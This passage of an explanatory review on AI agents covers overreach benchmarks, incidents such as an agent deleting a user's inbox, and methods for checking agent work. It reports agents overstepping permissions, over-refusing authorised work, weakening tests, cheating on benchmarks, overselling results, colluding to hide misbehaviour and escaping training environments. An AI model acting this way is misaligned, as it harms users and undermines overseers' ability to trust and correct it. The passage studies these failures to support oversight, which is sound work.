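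The paper goes too far in suggesting that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them, because the researchers built every task around a known source of trouble. The benchmark could also miss other kinds of overreach, since they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed and no run lasted much more than five minutes. *SNARE* reports a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents, but its scenarios were also designed to provoke overreach. In one of them, all four agents leaked the passwords of a live system during an ordinary data migration.

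Overreach seems to depend heavily on the task. When Zhang and colleagues ran each of 30 tasks three times with every combination of model and harness, 24.3% of these sets of three runs contained at least one case of overreach. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). An agent that behaves well on one task may therefore overreach repeatedly on another.

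### Reading a record before checking permission

An agent can also break rules that its user cannot waive. A company's agent often has wider access than the employee giving it instructions, so it has to check what that employee is allowed to see or do. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents make these checks in the right order.

Each task has two versions with the same request but different facts in the company's records, so the request is authorised in only one of them. For example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's bank details only if the recipient has passed verification, but it might open them before it finishes checking. If the recipient failed verification, the agent can still correctly refuse to pay, but it has already read a record it had no authority to open. To pass, an agent must avoid violations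 in both versions and finish the work in the authorised one.

Zhao and Lin analysed 6,246 runs by 11 model configurations on 100 tasks, and found 1,115 violations in the unauthorised versions of the tasks. In 78.3% of the violations, the agent read protected records too early, and about four in five of these reads came at its first step. In another 12.4%, the agent changed or disclosed something before it had enough evidence. In the remaining 9.3%, the agent had already found the evidence it needed but made the wrong decision.

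These shares depend on the choice of tasks, since 42 of the 100 restrict what an agent may read. But Zhao and Lin also gave four models unmodified requests from a separate set of tasks, which they had finalized before testing any model, and the only violations there were early reads.

The two best models had almost the same overall score but failed in opposite ways.

| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
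|---|---|---|
| Passed both versions | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Violation in the unauthorised version | 7.7% | 34.3% |
| Finished authorised work | 66.8% | 91.7% |
| Refused or deferred authorised work | 31.8% | 7.3% |

Neon's only violations in the unauthorised versions were early reads, and it never made a forbidden payment or change. If a company didn't mind early reads, Neon's score would rise to 92.7% and Astra's only to 64.8%. A company that handles medical records would probably prefer Astra, even though its staff would have to do more of the work themselves.

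### How failures change with more autonomy

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 into 12 kinds of failure. They use "agent" broadly, so their collection includes chatbots and voice assistants. They rated autonomy as low when a person was involved at each step, and high when the system worked alone between contacts with a person. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but took different forms at each.

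| Failure | With low autonomy | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the request | Asked for a more professional headshot, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin | After a maintainer rejected its code, an agent published a post attacking him |
| An error that nobody notices | A consultancy delivered a government report with invented references | A coding agent reversed an access check, and more than 170 apps went out with the fault |
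| No time to intervene | A phone alert announced a darts champion before the final | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| No effective repair | A false claim about a journalist returned three days after its removal | An agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not restore the place |

Systems with low autonomy usually failed by producing a wrong statement or picture, which did damage only if somebody believed or used it. Failures with high autonomy were more often actions, which could affect people who had never used the system. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw the problem but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy.

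A collection of incidents cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs at each level of autonomy went well. Agents went beyond the request in about 38% of both the low-autonomy incidents (170 of 453) and the high-autonomy ones (91 of 242), but autonomy could still affect how often this happens per run. If 100 such incidents came from a million low-autonomy runs and another 100 from 10,000 high-autonomy runs, the high-autonomy rate would be 100 times as high.

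The collection is also selective because journalists prefer dramatic cases, companies keep many failures private, and some failures go unnoticed. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some differences may come from newer products. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the two databases contain roughly 230 more qualifying records.

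Testers and developers disclosed some of the most serious cases of 2026 themselves. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity exercise (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own agents, Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg. Agents in security tests have unusual goals and tools, so these cases are weak evidence of how often an office agent would overreach.

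### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini in OpenClaw, the open-source harness that Kirgis and colleagues also used. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

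The real inbox was much larger and filled the context window, so OpenClaw replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk. One command targeted every message older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.

At 6:00 pm Yue messaged the agent to ask what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes.

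When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds" of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction at the time, because Yue's question repeated it. The agent then added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file survives the summarising step, whereas the original instruction was only in the conversation. Readers also told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises "stop" on its own. Her messages contained other words, so the harness may have passed them to the model as ordinary text.

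Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with a test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox had been too small to trigger the summary, so she had not tested the step that failed. The agent didn't need permission to delete anything, because Yue had asked only for suggestions. With read-only access, it could not have deleted her email even after losing the instruction.

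Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the agent's message mentions trashing and archiving, which a user can often undo. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), created almost four months later from a single news article, records only that the agent tried to delete emails. A researcher could not tell from the database whether Yue got her messages back, even though the case is well known.

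### What reduces overreach, and what it costs

Narrower access is the most dependable protection, although the evidence for it comes from incidents such as Yue's, not from controlled trials. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used an access key that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletions. AuthorizationBench and DeputyBench cannot measure the benefit of narrower access, because both left the forbidden actions available by design. The drawback of narrower access is that an agent must stop and wait when it needs access it does not have. None of these studies measured how much work that would leave unfinished.

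Explicit limits have better experimental support. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents ordinary tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%, and raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across products. They take this as a sign that agents follow the wording of a stated limit but are poor at inferring unstated ones.

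Zhao and Lin tried a checklist of about sixty words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without giving the answers. On 12 tasks with restricted records, it raised the four models' success rates, which had ranged from 31% to 86%, to at least 97%. The agents still finished all the authorised work. However, the sample was small, and only one model's improvement across all 24 tasks remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

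Somebody also has to know which limits apply to write them down, and an agent can break even a clear limit. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Important limits should therefore be in the permission rules as well as the request.

Making actions reversible does not prevent overreach, but it limits the damage. The evidence again comes from incidents. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Most of the files were lost. The hydrologist could have an agent move duplicates to a holding folder for 30 days and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. The agent would still finish its work, but this would use some storage and delay the final deletion. Neither measure can undo an agent's reading of a confidential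 record, the most common violation in DeputyBench.

Confirmation can help when an action is hard to undo. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked the user something before completing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose whether to ask, so they may have asked more often on tasks with more obvious limits. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas people in Yan's experiment with user-written permission rules approved many of them.

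Agents also ask too late. In 68% of the runs with both a question and overreach, the first question came after the first forbidden action. The harness should therefore trigger the request for approval, rather than rely on the model to recognise the need. A harness that asks more often may not be enough. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises Qu and colleagues' finding that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached substantially less than more permissive products. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests OpenHands had almost no advantage, with an overreach rate of 18.1% compared with just under 20% for the other two harnesses.

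Each confirmation pauses the work, and an agent that is too cautious leaves much of it undone. GPT 6.2 Sol refused or deferred 45% of the authorised requests in DeputyBench. Requiring approval only for a short list of consequential actions limits both problems. The hydrologist could list deleting original data, spending money, sending anything outside the organisation and opening confidential records. The agent could do everything else without asking, including the whole search for duplicates.

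## Checking the work an agent hands back

An agent can stay within its authority, finish without an error message and still hand back a wrong answer. The user then has to find the mistake without redoing the whole job. The checks that take the least effort should come first, since bad work often fails one of them.

### Five checks in order

Suppose the hydrologist asks an agent whether July water temperatures have risen at the twelve stations since 2000. The agent returns a script, a table and a two-page summary that gives an average rise of 0.9 degrees.

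1. Did the agent do the right task? It may have averaged whole years, or used air temperatures because they had fewer gaps. The hydrologist can find out in a minute by comparing the table with the request.
2. Does the evidence exist? The figures in the summary should appear in the table, the cited pages should open, and the trajectory should contain every test that the agent reports having run.
3. Does the result reproduce? The hydrologist copies the original readings and the script to an empty folder and runs the script. If the answer changes, the agent may have edited something by hand or used a file that it did not hand over.
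4. Does it hold on a held-out test? A script with a mistake will reproduce the mistake, so the hydrologist runs it on a thirteenth station whose trend is already known.
5. What did the agent leave out? It may have dropped several cool recent Julys because they had missing days, which could create a warming trend by itself.

If the work fails any check, the later ones are unnecessary. The last check requires the most knowledge of the subject, because nothing in the files shows what is missing. Asking the agent to list excluded data and failed attempts helps.

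Software could do more of the checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that programming tools should show whether the code ran and whether anyone compared its output with known values or an independent reference. The paper also describes how scientists compare results with what they expect from their knowledge of the data. For example, a hydrologist who saw an average July temperature of 4 degrees would suspect an error before reading the script.

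### A suitable check for each kind of work

| Work | Cheapest reliable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Recompute one or two cases by another method | Errors that affect only the other cases |
| A repair to a program | Run a test that failed before the change, then the whole test suite | Behaviour without a test, and code that a maintainer would reject |
| A rewritten program | Give the old and new versions the same input | Faults that both versions contain |
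| A report with citations | Open the pages behind the claims that matter most | Evidence that the agent never found |
| A trained model | Score it once on sealed data, as in the Athanor campaign | Future data unlike the sealed set |
| A formal proof | Read the statement and run independent proof checkers | Whether the theorem is useful |
| A research conclusion | Ask how large an effect the test could detect, then repeat it on new data | A better question that nobody asked |

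Checking a few items at random can easily miss errors. If four of a report's 40 citations are wrong, a reader who opens five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four, and a reader who opens 20 has a 95% chance. Someone with time for only five should choose those that support the main conclusion.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and a one-hour check catches every failure. The user always spends an hour checking and, half the time, another eight hours doing the task by hand. The expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, so delegating saves three hours.

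Now suppose the check misses one failure in five, and a missed failure costs 40 hours, perhaps because colleagues have already built on the result. Of all attempts, 40% are failures that the check catches and 10% are failures that it misses:

1 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.2 hours

The user would do better to spend the eight hours. If the person needs T hours for the task, the check takes c hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, the check misses a share m of failures, and each missed failure costs L hours, the formula is

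expected cost = c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × T + m × L]

The table applies it to a few other cases, with T at 8 hours and L at 40.

| Agent's success rate | Check | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 20.0 |
| 50% | One hour, misses one failure in five | 8.2 |
| 50% | Two hours, misses one failure in twenty | 6.8 |
| 90% | One hour, misses one failure in five | 2.4 |
| 98% | One hour, misses one failure in five | 1.3 |
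| 98% | None | 0.8 |

A second hour spent checking the weaker agent's work saves more time than it takes. For the strongest agent, even one hour of checking takes more time than it saves, so it makes sense to check only a sample of its work. A one-hour check saves time overall only if the agent fails more than about 4% of the time. If a missed failure wasted 400 hours, that threshold would fall to about 0.3%.

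A result that passes an imperfect check can still be wrong. In the 8.2-hour case, 60% of attempts pass the check: 50% are successes and 10% are missed failures, so one in six accepted results is wrong. The formula also leaves out the time needed to write the request and the chance that a failed attempt is partly usable. The hardest number to estimate is usually m, and an agent that describes its failures as successes will raise it.

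### How reward hacking and overstated reports arise

If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, it can earn as much by weakening the tests as by fixing the code. Training then makes it more likely to weaken tests again. Rogero (2026) describes a severe case at OpenAI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, when the system crashed. The company revoked the models' access and repaired the faults but continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

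Overstated reports can arise in the same way if a rater or another model scores an agent's summary without checking the work behind it. Some overstated reports have a more innocent cause. For example, an agent may add a link to a website, see that the new version went live and report that the link works, although it could not log in to check the page.

### How often evaluators find them

In June 2025, METR tested whether instructions would stop reward hacking. Rogero reports that the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and did not change when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." It fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack" but rose to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Instructions like these are therefore a poor safeguard, though the figures come from older models in a setting where cheating was possible.

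A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The treatment of these runs changed the estimated 50% time horizon enormously:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
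|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, a document that developers publish with a new model.

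Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in June 2026. According to Rogero, the auditing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved known solutions. An ordinary user might be glad to get an existing fix, but retrieving one makes a benchmark score misleading. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

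The best evidence on everyday work comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research group Transluce. It covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own staff. Transluce used a model to look for overselling, where an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than it was. A separate rubric covered agents that weakened tests or reviews without permission.

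| Behaviour | Public sessions | Severe cases | Transluce's own sessions | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakening tests or reviews | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about the design of a program, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen. The agent invented a choice for each question, recorded these as the user's decisions and saved the file for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

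The figure of a third of sessions is based on a broad definition. False claims counted even if they concerned a side issue or the agent corrected them three messages later. The public sessions mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a current model, and one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks. The large difference between the two sets of sessions suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

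### Signs in a trajectory

A user who has the trajectory can compare the agent's final message with what it did. Several patterns deserve a closer look:

- The agent reports that the tests passed, but no command ran them, or the last run ended in an error.
- A background job finished, but the agent never opened its output.
- The agent edited a test or used an option that skips checks, such as `--no-verify` in Git.
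- It opened files that the task did not require, especially those used for scoring.
- One score is far better than the rest, or the agent ran nearly the same experiment many times and reported only the best result.

Each of these can be innocent. For example, a test may be wrong and need changing. The change is acceptable if the agent had permission to make it and mentioned it in its report.

High scores reveal only some of the cheating. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR researchers first read the o3 runs with suspiciously high scores. In the three groups of tasks where they found cheating, they then read every run and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. They also had a model flag suspicious runs on other tasks, but both methods produced many false alarms. METR now combines models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people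 review each flagged run.

Reading the agent's chain of thought can also help reveal cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit. The rest did not, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. Chains of thought may also become less informative if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, because models can learn to hide the reasoning and continue to cheat.

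### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read an agent's whole trajectory in minutes and is well suited to comparing the agent's claims with it. It can check whether the agent ran a test it reported, recompute a total or open every citation. In the shadow evaluations of open-ended research, an AI reviewer also raised many of the same objections as the human experts.

Reviewers do worse when they have to notice what is missing. Transluce had trouble detecting omissions, such as an agent calling a change ready to merge when it had never started the required reviews. To find one, a reviewer had to check the entire session. Transluce also decided not to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove that an agent could easily have done more.

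Judging whether an idea is good is harder still. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists evaluated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

A reviewer may also share the author's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors that don't come from a shared assumption. If they share no assumptions that cause errors, four errors remain. If ten of the errors come from one shared assumption, such as that every station reports in Celsius, the reviewer catches eight of the other ten, and twelve remain. A second copy of the reviewer would reduce the four errors to fewer than one, but the twelve only to about ten, because it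 would make the same assumption however carefully it read.

Two copies of a model could also cooperate to hide a fault. METR mentions an incident at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. In Transluce's sessions, some agents falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. The user or the harness should therefore start the review and receive its verdict directly.

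A reviewer is more independent if it gets the original request and data before it sees the agent's explanation, and if it recomputes the answer by another method. Using a reviewer model from another company may also help. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge the sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, and people reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

Planting known errors can show how much an AI or human reviewer misses. If an AI reviewer finds all 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, and real errors may be harder to spot. METR (2025) published 10,919 labeled agent transcripts because researchers had few realistic public examples for measuring a monitor's accuracy.

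### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof itself, written in Lean, but no ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof has 17 million lines, so someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it.

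Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer can check a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics, so nobody had to read all of this one. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. A short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no valid proof can exist. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it. For example, a version that covered only exponents divisible by four would follow from a case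 that Fermat proved himself.

The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote the statement. This was before anyone had a proof, so Claude had no opportunity to choose an easier statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.

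They also had to make sure the code was complete and the checkers were sound. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. They exported that proof in a form that could not run commands, in case the source contained malicious code, and ran several independent checkers on it. Researchers had found bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers during 2026, so an agent might in principle have exploited one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Two checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, and Breitner wrote one of them.

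For other theorems, the statement is much harder to check. Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Of 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

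With a proof checker, people can examine a statement instead of millions of lines of proof. The hydrologist can't check the claim that shade keeps a river cool this way, because only measurements of the river can test it. Even a valid proof can be hard to understand, so mathematicians still have work to do after the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to efforts to explain the proof's new ideas.

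### Whether checking has become the bottleneck

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

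Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. The effort required also varies by field. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu points out that checking may mean reviewing code or a proof in computer science and mathematics, but running laboratory experiments in the life sciences.

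The survey is evidence of a partial shift. Fewer than half of the scientists reported one, and the later stages include collecting data and running experiments, which were slow long before AI. Participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time savings. The survey also did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, so a longer backlog may contain many ideas that are not worth testing.

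Other studies suggest that people check selectively. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and more often when a task required greater expertise. The messages don't record any checking the academics did outside ChatGPT.

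In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who review research on new drugs said they had found invented publications and wrong citations in AI output. Several checked the output against the original papers. One stopped using AI to find literature because it had invented too many sources.
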